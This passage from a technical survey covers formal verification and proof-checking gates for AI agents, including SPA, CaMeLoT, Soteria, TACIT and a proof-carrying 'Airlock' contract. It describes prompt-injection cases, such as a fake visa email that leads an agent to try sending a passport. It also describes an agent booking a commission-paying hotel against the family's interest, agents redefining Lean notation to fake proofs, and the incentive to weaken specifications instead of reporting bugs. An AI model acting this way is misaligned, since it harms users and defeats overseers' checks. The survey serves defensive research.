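  | readMail (next : String → Plan)
      (h : ∀ mail, Safe (next mail)) : Safe (.readMail next)
  | sendMail (address text : String) (next : Plan)
      (inside : address ∈ staff) (h : Safe next) :
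      Safe (.sendMail address text next)
```

A plan can finish with an answer, read the mail and continue, or send a text to an address and continue. The second definition lists the only ways to prove that a plan is safe. Sending mail requires a proof that the address belongs to the staff. Reading mail requires a proof that the rest of the plan is safe for every text the inbox might contain, including the malicious message.

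Michelle's summary has a short proof because the plan never sends anything:

```
theorem summary_safe (summarise : String → String) :
    Safe (.readMail fun mail => .finish (summarise mail)) :=
  .readMail _ fun _ => .finish _
```

A plan that replies to whatever address it finds in the inbox has no such proof, since the address could be anyone's. The plan could instead test whether the address is on the staff list and send the mail only if it is, much as `propose` tested the amount of a payment. The protection also depends on the program that carries out the plan. If that program secretly forwarded mail while handling `readMail`, the theorem would still be true, because it covers only the plan.

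### Correct steps with false data

Even when a program's steps are fixed in advance, the data that flows through them can be malicious. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. A plan to fetch the invoice, read the account number and pay is what the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. The attack can also be delayed. If the agent saves the invoice on Monday, it may use the false number when the user asks for payment on Tuesday.

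SPA, the system they built, gives each value two labels, one for how secret it is and one for how trustworthy it is. A value calculated from two others is as secret as the more secret one and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. If the labels are numbers, c for secrecy and i for trustworthiness (integrity), the rule is:

(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

Each tool has a maximum secrecy level and a minimum trust level for its inputs. A payment tool might accept only trusted inputs, so SPA would reject the invoice plan before it ran. Using a language model to extract the account number would not help, because the model's output inherits the invoice's labels.

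SPA also applies the labels of a condition to every step that depends on it. For example, a plan might pay a fixed sum to a known supplier only if an email contains the word "approved". The sum and the account are trusted, but the sender of the email decides whether the payment happens, so the payment step also carries the email's labels.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds advance checks to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also separates planning from untrusted data. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL checks the labels as the plan runs. Before the plan runs, CaMeLoT translates it into a finite set of states and gives the result to a model checker.

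One example plan reads the messages in a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and emails him. Anyone who posts in the channel could supply a false address. The model checker returns the steps by which the untrusted address reaches the tool that sends the email, and the planning model uses them to write a better plan.

A checker that examines the whole plan can also enforce rules about what an agent must do later. A gate can require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. But when an agent opens an incident ticket, the call contains no information about whether the agent will later close it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan for a security team, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express,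 so the result does not show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

### Checked plans on customer-service tasks

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, tested plan checking on 207 tasks, most of them in customer service. One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a trip, that no part of it has been flown. In their example, the agent's plan looks up the booking and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. The verifier Dafny finds that the required check is missing, and the agent has to repair the plan.

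Soteria never broke a formalised rule with any of the four language models tested. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. It completed only 18.6% of a third set of tasks, which involved long procedures with files and documents.

Soteria relies on a monitor that checks each call at run time to eliminate violations. On the airline tasks, plan verification alone reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Adding the monitor brought both to zero. In Soteria, a language model carries out the plan and can depart from it, whereas Meijer's plans run on an ordinary program. Soteria also lets the agent proceed with a partly verified plan if it runs out of attempts. The plan still helps the agent finish its task by showing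 what to do next when the monitor blocks a call.

"Zero violations" also depends on the rules. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each set of tasks, writing 24 to 41 rules with a language model's help. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones.

### Capability types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a type checker to control what an agent's program can do. A *capability* is a value that gives a program access to something, such as a file or the network. A program without a network capability cannot send anything over the network.

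The TACIT system uses the programming language Scala 3 with *capture checking*, an experimental feature that records in a function's type which capabilities the function holds. If `f` is a file, a function that writes text to it has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `{f}` is the *capture set* and `Unit` means that the function returns nothing useful. This type refers to a value in the program, `f`, as a dependent type does, but it can express far less than a type in Lean. A function with a plain arrow, such as `String -> Int`, holds no capabilities, so it can calculate a result but cannot write, print or send anything.

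This distinction lets an agent work with secrets it is not allowed to see. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`:

```
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]

val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(text => text.length)      // accepted
secret.map(text => f.write(text))    // rejected
```

The method `map` applies a function to the secret, but accepts only functions with a plain arrow. A function that counts the characters compiles, but one that writes them to a file needs the capability `f`, so the program does not compile. The count stays in a wrapper, and if the agent prints it, the user sees the number while the agent sees only asterisks. To summarise a secret contract, the program can pass it to a separate, trusted language model, which returns a wrapped summary.

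A capability, such as access to a folder, can also be limited to one block of code. The compiler then rejects any result that would allow that access outside the block. Ordinary Scala has features, such as unchecked type casts, that could get around these rules, so agents have to write in a "safe mode" that forbids them.

A TACIT agent can run one piece of code, read the result and then write the next, so it doesn't have to plan everything in advance. The compiler checks each piece before it runs. Because the agent reads results before writing more code, a malicious email can still influence it, but only within the capabilities it holds. If the agent holds a capability to pay any account, the email might lead it to pay the wrong one.

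### Experiments with TACIT

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project that contained passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks and added 11 direct requests for secrets, for 131 trials per model. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, but neither model leaked anything with it. The wrapper did not hinder ordinary work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of those tasks with it and 83.3% without it, although part of that gap may come from Sonnet running out of time.

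Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. One of 1,926 attacks on two models succeeded. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended a different one, which counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers describe TACIT's task success as comparable to CaMeL's, but on office tasks the model o4-mini-high completed 53% with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL.

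Agents seem to lose little performance when they write typed programs instead of calling tools directly. On customer-service tasks, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT. MiniMax solved 41.7% of a set of programming tasks with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

TACIT does not check whether the agent's answer is right. A program could also leak a secret bit by bit through the time it takes to run, and the type checker cannot check any outside command the program starts.

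### Workflows in Lean

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to check whether the steps of an agent's workflow fit together. A workflow here is a graph of steps, each with an instruction in ordinary language. Lean4Agent checks it in three layers:

- The first layer checks the structure, for example that no step reads a variable that nothing has written.
- The second gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need.
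- The third examines the record of an actual run to find the step that went wrong. It uses Lean for exact conditions and a language model for vague ones.

The second layer caught a bug-fixing workflow whose last step needed evidence from an earlier step but had no access to the earlier conversation. The layer's proofs assume that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that meets the postconditions, an assumption called LLMExec. Lean therefore proves that the workflow makes sense provided the model produces such results, which is the least certain part of the system.

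Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the averages were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each benchmark used only six workflows, so other differences between the workflows may explain part of the gap.

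A language model also wrote the conditions for each step. A manual review found errors in 36 of 1,460, and correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

When a verified workflow failed on a task, a tool called LeanEvolve revised the workflow and tried again. This solved another 7.5% of the programming problems, but the second attempt could also use test results from the first. The paper questions had no such feedback. On 20 that the agents had initially got wrong, revisions guided by Lean4Agent solved about 22%, while revisions by a language model alone solved 15%. Lean4Agent seems useful for making agents more reliable, but it does not stop them from leaking data or overspending.

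### The Bastion proposal

Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, propose a system called Bastion that would combine capabilities with the full dependent types of F*. An agent would write its program with a fixed set of commands, such as these:

```
type Cmd a
val readfile  : path -> Cmd string
val writefile : path -> string -> Cmd ()
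```

Here `Cmd a` is the type of commands that return a value of type `a`. The set of commands takes two lists as parameters, one of folders the agent may only read and one of folders it may also write to. Because the definition of `Cmd` is hidden, the agent can combine the commands but cannot create new ones.

The designers would then use *Dijkstra monads* to prove that the commands stay within the permitted folders. These types attach a specification to each command, such as its weakest precondition. This proof would cover every program an agent could build from the commands.

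A second AI model could narrow the agent's permissions for a particular task. Bastion would subtract the permissions this model lists from the agent's normal ones, so one can prove that the second model never adds any. The types could also require the agent to supply a proof, for example that an environmental project is likely to have its intended effect. Such a proof would need a reliable formal model of the world. Omar and colleagues described a plan for a prototype and reported no measurements.

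### What a plan cannot settle in advance

An agent cannot plan some tasks until it has read something. If a user writes "do what my landlord's email asks", a plan fixed before the agent reads the email cannot contain the right steps, and the design is meant to prevent the email from supplying them. A plan can branch on what the agent reads, for example by paying a bill under 500 euros and asking the user about a larger one, but the planner has to foresee the cases.

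Strict rules about data also block legitimate tasks. SPA reduced the success rate of one standard attack on AgentDojo to zero, but its label checks reduced the share of tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang found that the main cause was legitimate plans that used untrusted data in important actions. The bill-paying agent has this problem with every bill, since the account numbers arrive by email. It could take only the supplier's name from the email and look up the account number in an approved list. Even then, SPA would treat the number as untrusted, because the number inherits the label of the name used to find it. Someone would have to decide that anything on the approved list counts as trusted.

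SPA also gives the planner only one attempt, so an attacker cannot keep adjusting a plan until the checker accepts it. CaMeLoT and Soteria allow repairs, which makes some rejected plans usable but also reveals to the planner why the checker rejected them.

Some facts, such as who has access to a shared file, are unknown until the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues could therefore fully check only 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in advance. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrustworthy unless it can be verified, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. In a test without attacks, CaMeLoT and CaMeL both blocked the agent's plan in 17 of 97 ordinary tasks.

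The remaining budget is another such fact, because other payments may reduce it after the checker has accepted the plan. Each payment therefore still needs to be checked when it is made.

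## Requiring a proof for each action

A gate can determine directly whether an agent's payment is safe, or it can just check a proof that the agent sends. The second approach comes from operating systems research in the 1990s.

### Proof-carrying code

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee wanted to let applications run their own code inside the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can damage everything else on the computer. They tried this with packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. The operating system publishes a safety policy under which a filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes.

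Whoever writes a filter sends its machine code to the operating system with a proof that the code follows the policy. The operating system uses the code to work out what statement must be proved, much as Dafny does with weakest preconditions, and checks that the proof establishes it. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the system checks the proof by type checking, as Lean does. The checker was about five pages of C code.

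The untrusted side does the harder work of finding a proof. This took 5 to 10 seconds when no human help was needed, while checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the code is still safe.

A filter with a proof needs no safety checks while it runs. Necula and Lee's filters ran about ten times as fast as those in a standard system that interprets each filter and tests its memory accesses. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on their network, one filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

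### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the same division of labour to the tool calls of AI agents. A packet filter arrives as a complete program with one proof, whereas their agent sends a new proof with each call, so it can read the result of one call before choosing the next.

In the travel contract, the agency's agent has to arrange three hotel nights and a visa for the family. It runs inside the Airlock, which checks its proofs and holds the family's passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. Both parties check the Airlock's software before they sign. The agent can act only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and settle the contract. Three clauses must hold at every instant:

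- spent ≤ 2000
- disclosed ⊆ {consulate}
- rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booking of a hotel h

The first counts money as soon as the agent commits it, but leaves out the agency's 300 euros. The second allows the passport to go only to the consulate.

Each tool has a *model*, which lists the states that may arise during a call. For a 900-euro booking, the model might include a state in which nothing has changed and one in which the record contains the booking and 900 more euros of spending. The model must cover failures and half-finished operations as well as successes.

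The contract also defines the agent's *view*, the part of the state it can see. Here the agent sees the records and the mail it has downloaded, but not the contents of the passport.

From the clauses, the model and the view, the Airlock works out the proof obligation for each call. Leaving out delays, it looks like this in Lean:

```
def Obligation {State View : Type}
    (clauses : State → Prop) (view : State → View)
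    (model : State → State → Prop) (v : View) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, view s = v → clauses s →
    (∃ s', model s s') ∧ (∀ s', model s s' → clauses s')
```

The agent must consider every state `s` that matches what it sees and meets the clauses. From each such state, the model must allow at least one next state `s'`, and every `s'` it allows must meet the clauses. This is the weakest precondition of the call, applied to all the states the agent cannot rule out. Without the requirement of at least one next state, a model that allowed none would satisfy the condition trivially.

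### A rejected booking and an injected email

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agent is not acting in the family's interests. Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for 260 euros. Nobody has rated the hotel, so the booking would break the third clause. The obligation is false, so no proof of it can pass a sound checker. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records the first answer and reuses it.

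The agent then turns to Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and proposes to pay 900 euros for the first night. Whether or not the booking succeeds, spending is at most 900 euros and every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7. The agent can prove this, so the Airlock makes the booking.

Next, the agent downloads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent falls for this prompt injection and tries to send the passport. The call would add a recipient other than the consulate to the list of disclosures, so it lacks a valid proof and the Airlock rejects it. The Airlock does not identify the email as an attack, just as it did not identify the agency's conflict of interest, because it only checks for a valid proof.

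The agent also tries to collect the 300 euros early. The model of the settlement tool allows a next state only if the goal holds, meaning that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. While the visa is pending, the "at least one next state" part of the obligation is false, so the agent cannot prove the obligation. Once the visa arrives, the agent can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

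The Airlock has to write each obligation itself. If the agent could supply the statement along with the proof, it could prove a statement about a harmless action and then perform a different one. Letting the agent define notation is also risky, because it could redefine the text of the obligation to mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited a Lean submission system in this way. The Airlock can prevent this by building the obligation directly in the language of Lean's kernel, which the agent's notation does not affect.

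### Hidden facts and changes during a call

An agent often has to act without knowing the full state. Suppose another person can withdraw up to 200 euros from the payment account with the 2,000-euro limit, and the agent can't see this. The agent has spent 1,400 euros, and each payment costs 15 euros in fees. Its proof has to cover the case in which the other person withdraws the full 200 euros, so its next payment can be at most 385 euros.

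The result of a payment may also be unknown. If the connection to the bank fails after the agent sends 580 euros, the bank may or may not have received the instruction. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment tool that deals with this by keeping a ledger. Before it contacts the bank, the tool records an identifier and the most that the bank may charge, here 595 euros including the fee. The entry stays even if no answer comes. A second attempt uses the same identifier, so the bank does not pay twice. For each instruction j, three amounts must satisfy

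charged(j) ≤ authorised(j) ≤ recorded(j)

Adding these up over all instructions shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the clause keeps within the budget. This assumes that the bank never charges more than it was authorised to.

Some quantities change while the agent does nothing, so between calls the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, which can wait, correct the situation or end the contract. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs jobs on rented computers. Suppose the jobs cost up to 10 euros a minute, take up to 3 minutes to stop, and have a budget of 2,000 euros. The clause then has to reserve 30 euros for stopping them. If each control step waits for 5 minutes, the wait can add another 50 euros, so it is allowed only while the bill is at most 1,920 euros. Above that, the control step stops the jobs.

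The bill also grows while the agent looks for a proof, so the agent proves that its call will still be safe after up to n control steps. Suppose the bill stands at 1,500 euros and the agent wants to buy data for 300 euros, which takes up to a minute. After three steps the bill may have reached 1,650 euros. The purchase, the charges that build up during that minute and the reserve bring the total to 1,990 euros. After four steps the total would be 2,040 euros, which is over budget, so the agent can allow for at most three. If its proof is not ready within three steps, it has to start again from a newer view. It also has to start again if another of its calls has run in the meantime, so two purchases cannot both rely on the same remaining budget.

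### The theorems and their assumptions

The guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

| | Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Sound checking | Every statement whose proof the checker accepts is true |
| A2 | Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that can really arise during a permitted call, including changes that other people cause |
| A3 | Start and control | The contract starts only in a state that meets the clauses, and control steps keep it in such states |
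| A4 | Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its algorithm, with one operation at a time, a new reading after each, and at most one call per proof |
| A5 | Fidelity | The recorded state correctly describes the world |
| A6 | Adequacy | If a correct record meets the clauses, the world is safe, and if it meets the goal, the intended result has come about |
| A7 | Isolation | The agent can affect the world, the records and running tools only through calls that the Airlock selects |

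Write C for the clauses, s(t) for the recorded state at time t, and w(t) for the world at that time. The first theorem concerns the records:

A1 to A4 ⇒ C(s(t)) at every instant t from the start of the contract until it closes

The proof is an induction like the one for the budget in Lean, but it also covers the states in the middle of a call. It does not depend on how the agent chose its calls or found its proofs.

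A second theorem extends the guarantee to the world:

A1 to A6 ⇒ Safe(w(t)) at every such instant

Safe is a formal statement of the protection the parties want, for example that the hotels never charge more than 2,000 euros in total. Isolation (A7) makes the result independent of the agent. If A2 and A5 are established for each tool running while the agent is absent, they hold for every agent, including a malicious one. Without isolation, A2 and A5 would have to cover whatever a particular agent might do by bypassing the Airlock.

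Other theorems cover how a contract ends. Under A1 to A4, a contract of the standard form ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts because its starting conditions are not met, it settles from a state in which the goal holds, or it terminates after a control step finds a reason to end it. This assumes that only the settlement and control tools can change the contract's status. Under all seven assumptions, the goal also holds in the world when settlement begins. If the clauses include a deadline and the recorded time is accurate, settlement or termination begins by the deadline. The theorems do not guarantee that the bank completes the transfer or that the agent finishes its task.

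Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of the definitions and proofs, with the assumptions stated explicitly. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a real bank or hotel behaves as its model describes.

If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees, even when the agent is isolated and every tool call has a proof. The family therefore has to count that company as a recipient of its data or require the model to run somewhere protected.

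### Ratings from an appointed expert

The hotel clause depends on a model and a prompt that the parties chose in advance. The tool's model allows any rating the expert might give, so the agent cannot prove anything about a hotel until it has asked. A pending request does not count as a rating.

Recording the expert's first answer stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets one it prefers, but it also preserves a bad first answer. The hotel also influences the answer, because it writes the description the expert reads. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specifying what evidence it receives, and agreeing on when new evidence justifies another rating. They did not test whether these measures work.

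### When the agent finds no proof

If the agent cannot find a proof, the call does not run, even if it would have been harmless. The obligation may be true but too hard to prove in the time allowed, or it may be false only because the model allows for unrealistic outcomes. For example, if the model of a hotel's website allows for a surcharge of any size, the agent cannot prove that any booking fits the budget.

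The agent can repair a rejected proof, choose another action or pass the problem to a specialised prover. Lean's tactics should handle most of the travel contract's obligations, which involve only sums, comparisons and short lists. Developers can also prove facts about a payment tool once and reuse them in many contracts. If none of this helps, the task fails and the contract eventually ends with a refund.

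Nobody knows yet how often this would happen. The session with the two hotels is an illustration with schematic proofs, and Ciliberto and colleagues did not measure how long agents take to find the proofs, how many tasks they complete or what the system costs to run. They recommend that future evaluations report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, because a gate that rejected every call would allow no violations but complete no tasks.

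### The Lean-Agent Protocol

In a related proposal from finance, *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes a gate called the Lean-Agent Protocol for agents that trade on behalf of a firm. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, the gate forms the conjecture that the trade satisfies the rules, and allows the trade only if Lean proves the conjecture.

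Suppose the firm has 100 million dollars available and the agent proposes to buy 50,000 Apple shares at 200 dollars each. The trade costs 10 million dollars, exactly 10% of the capital, so the conjecture is true and Lean can prove it by calculation. But Rashie's example is a market order, which buys at whatever price is available. If the price rises by a dollar before the order goes through, the trade costs 10.05 million dollars and breaks the rule. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the model of the trading tool would have to include such price changes, so the agent could not prove that this order was safe. It could instead place an order with a maximum price.

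Rashie says each verification takes about 5 microseconds. This figure comes from Amazon's tests of the access-control language Cedar, and is the average time Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate one test input. In those tests, Lean runs as an ordinary compiled program and checks no proofs, because Cedar's developers proved their theorems beforehand. The Lean-Agent Protocol, by contrast, would have to state a conjecture, find a proof and check it for each trade. Rashie presents a plan for building and testing the system but no measurements of its speed.

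The legal claims are also Rashie's own, not a regulator's findings. Rashie claims that the protocol directly satisfies the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on market access, which requires brokers to have risk controls that are "reasonably designed" and under their "direct and exclusive control". Rashie argues that a filter based on a language model fails this standard because it might miss a bad trade. But the quoted words concern the quality of the controls and who is in charge of them, and don't require a proof. An ordinary program that compares each trade with a limit is also fully predictable.

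The translation from English is the weakest part of the design, as Rashie acknowledges. Lean accepts any well-formed rule, even one with the wrong meaning. For example, if the translation limits each trade to 10% of the capital available at the start of the day, ten trades can use all of it. An attacker might also get Aristotle to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, and Lean would then approve it. Rashie proposes a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which people compare Lean's verdicts with their own. The proposal also includes a sandbox to contain a successful attack, but it cannot contain an approved trade, because the order has to reach the market.

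### When a proof allows more than a fixed rule

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that requiring a proof for each action gives the agent more freedom than a fixed policy does. A policy that caps each of the three hotel nights at 600 euros keeps the trip within budget, since the total is at most 1,800 euros. But it forbids spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, even though that total, 1,900 euros, is also within budget. If the agent instead has to prove that each booking keeps the trip within budget, it can choose the 900-euro night.

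They also prove a general result. Call a gate safe if, whenever it admits a call, the call preserves the clauses from every state the agent cannot rule out. Then for every safe gate G, every call and every view v,

G(call, v) ⇒ Obligation(call, v)

A safe gate that works from the same models and the same view therefore cannot admit a call whose obligation is false. In some contracts, no algorithm can decide every obligation, so a safe gate that always reaches a decision by itself must reject some calls whose obligations are true.

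An agent that must prove each call safe may still be unable to make a safe call, because it has to find the proof first. The hotel example also compares proofs with a needlessly strict policy. A better policy would keep a running total and admit a booking if spent + amount ≤ 2000. That inequality is exactly the obligation for the budget clause, and a computer can check it with one addition and one comparison. The other two clauses of the travel contract can be checked against the list of approved recipients and the recorded ratings. A simple run-time check would therefore work as well as proofs for all three clauses. Its developers could prove once that it preserves them, as was done for the budget in Lean, and the agent would never have to prove anything.

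The two methods can also work together. A proof that a policy is safe meets the proof obligation for every call the policy allows. The gate could then handle routine payments with a quick check and require a new proof only when the agent proposes an action the policy does not cover.

Such cases are most likely when the action itself contains a program. Suppose the agent wants to install a script that sorts the family's mail and forwards invoices to their accountant, and a clause forbids sending out anything else. No algorithm can decide for every possible script whether it obeys this clause. A fixed policy could ban scripts altogether or check each message as the script sends it. With a proof requirement, the agent could install any script that it can prove safe, and the script would then run without further checks, as Necula and Lee's packet filters do. A proof would not reduce the number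 of checks on a payment, because each payment happens only once.

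## Whether the specification matches the intention and the world

A script that comes with a proof can run without review because the proof shows that it obeys a clause. Even with a valid proof, the script can still do damage if the clause leaves out something the family cares about or if the proof relies on a wrong description of their mail system. A proof checker only compares a proof with a formal statement, so people have to judge whether the statement expresses what the family meant and whether the description fits the real mail system.

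### Deleting two text files

Meijer gives an example of a specification that misses the point. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent has a tool that deletes every file matching a pattern, and to keep its plan short it calls the tool once with `*.txt`, which matches every text file. An obvious specification requires that the two files be gone at the end. In Lean it might look like this, where `after` lists the files that remain:

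```
def bothGone (after : List String) : Prop :=
  "foo.txt" ∉ after ∧ "bar.txt" ∉ after
```

Suppose the folder also contains thesis.txt and photo.jpg. After the call, only photo.jpg remains. Both foo.txt and bar.txt are gone, so the agent can prove that its plan meets the specification.

The user also expected the other files to stay, but few people would think of saying so. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty in 1969 and called it the *frame problem*. The remedy is a *frame condition*, which specifies what must not change:

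```
def deleteTask (before after : List String) : Prop :=
  bothGone after ∧
  ∀ f : String, f ≠ "foo.txt" → f ≠ "bar.txt" →
    (f ∈ after ↔ f ∈ before)
```

The plan now fails, because thesis.txt was in the folder before and is missing afterwards.

Meijer adds to the deletion tool's specification a frame condition requiring the tool to leave alone any file that doesn't match the pattern. Without it, nobody could prove that deleting foo.txt leaves thesis.txt in place. But the task needs its own frame condition, because a tool that deletes exactly the files matching `*.txt` still achieves `bothGone`, even though it deletes thesis.txt too.

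Even the longer specification compares only the names of files, so a plan that emptied thesis.txt and left it in place would pass. The user could add a condition on the contents of files, then another on who may open them. If the conditions covered every file on the computer, they would also forbid harmless changes, such as a new line in the system's log.

### Mathematical statements with the wrong meaning

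Mathematics is a good place to study such errors because the formal statement can usually be compared with a precise one in print. A Lean expert can easily spot the error in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, which is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Xena also describes statements that are much harder to check. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's main library, which does not yet define all the concepts involved.

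The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, because adding extra groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove.

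Sometimes the formal statement is correct but belongs to a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who hears that a paper has Lean code could easily assume it does.

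*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference between a right and a wrong statement can be. It gives three Lean versions of the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. The first is correct. The second omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, so it is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will discover the error. The third swaps "there exists" and "for every". It states that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

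The same swap would ruin a budget. The account's owner wants a single limit that no total ever exceeds:

∃ limit, ∀ total, total ≤ limit

With the order reversed, every total merely has to be below some limit or other:

∀ total, ∃ limit, total ≤ limit

Any amount of spending satisfies the second formula, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

### When an AI model writes the specification

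AI models now do much of the work of translating ordinary language into formal statements, and they tend to make a mistake that Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call *silent correction*, in which a wrong step in an argument becomes a true formal statement. *FaithformBench* tested eight models on steps from mathematical arguments, using steps that people had marked as correct and altering them to make them wrong. A faithful translator should turn a correct step into a true statement and a wrong one into a false statement.

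In one case, the original step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45. This is correct, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The altered step had 51 instead of 45. A model called Kimina translated it as follows:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Kimina had made x a natural number, although it had used a real number for the correct version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption `h` can never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 51.

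All four models trained specifically for translation often silently corrected wrong steps, and those that handled correct steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often. The test can only show a minimum error rate, because a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would pass without preserving any meaning.

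Type checking can lead an automated translator to correct mistakes that it should preserve. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 translations of correct steps to be unfaithful, compared with 22 of 117 translations of incorrect steps. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the mistake the system should have found. If a compliance officer wrote a contradictory rule, a similar translator could hide the contradiction and produce a rule nobody had chosen.

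Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a translation that compiles is also right. They had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. Of the translations, 87.2% compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and confirmed 54 as errors by majority vote. Compiler feedback accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of that increase consisted of translations the judges rejected.

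Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which worked in a single attempt without tools. It rejected 54 of the two models' translations that had compiled, but a closer review by two AI models found real errors in only four. One of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, so it was reviewing some of its own translations. The judges can also accept bad translations. In two audits of older systems, people disagreed with about 4% of acceptances. Still, gross mistranslation of textbook mathematics seems to have become rare within a year.

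Textbook statements are already fairly precise, although Zhang and colleagues found that 18 of the 227 were false as written or had lost their context. Rules for programs and agents usually start out vaguer. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes research on specifications that language models wrote for the Rust verifier Verus. Some of the specifications omitted necessary assumptions, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that rewarding an agent for completing a proof gives it an incentive to weaken the statement rather than report a bug.

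### Catching a wrong specification

Expert review is the most direct check, but experts disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each pair of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In one dispute, a translation left out a property because the type it used already guaranteed that property. Two reviewers considered the translation unfaithful and one accepted it.

Test cases are easier to judge than formulas. If an account has a limit of 2,000 euros, with 1,400 already spent and a fee of 15 on the next payment, its owner can say that a payment of 585 euros should go through and one of 586 should not. A specification that omits the fee allows the 586-euro payment, so this case exposes the mistake. The owner can answer without reading Lean, but has to think of a case where the fee matters.

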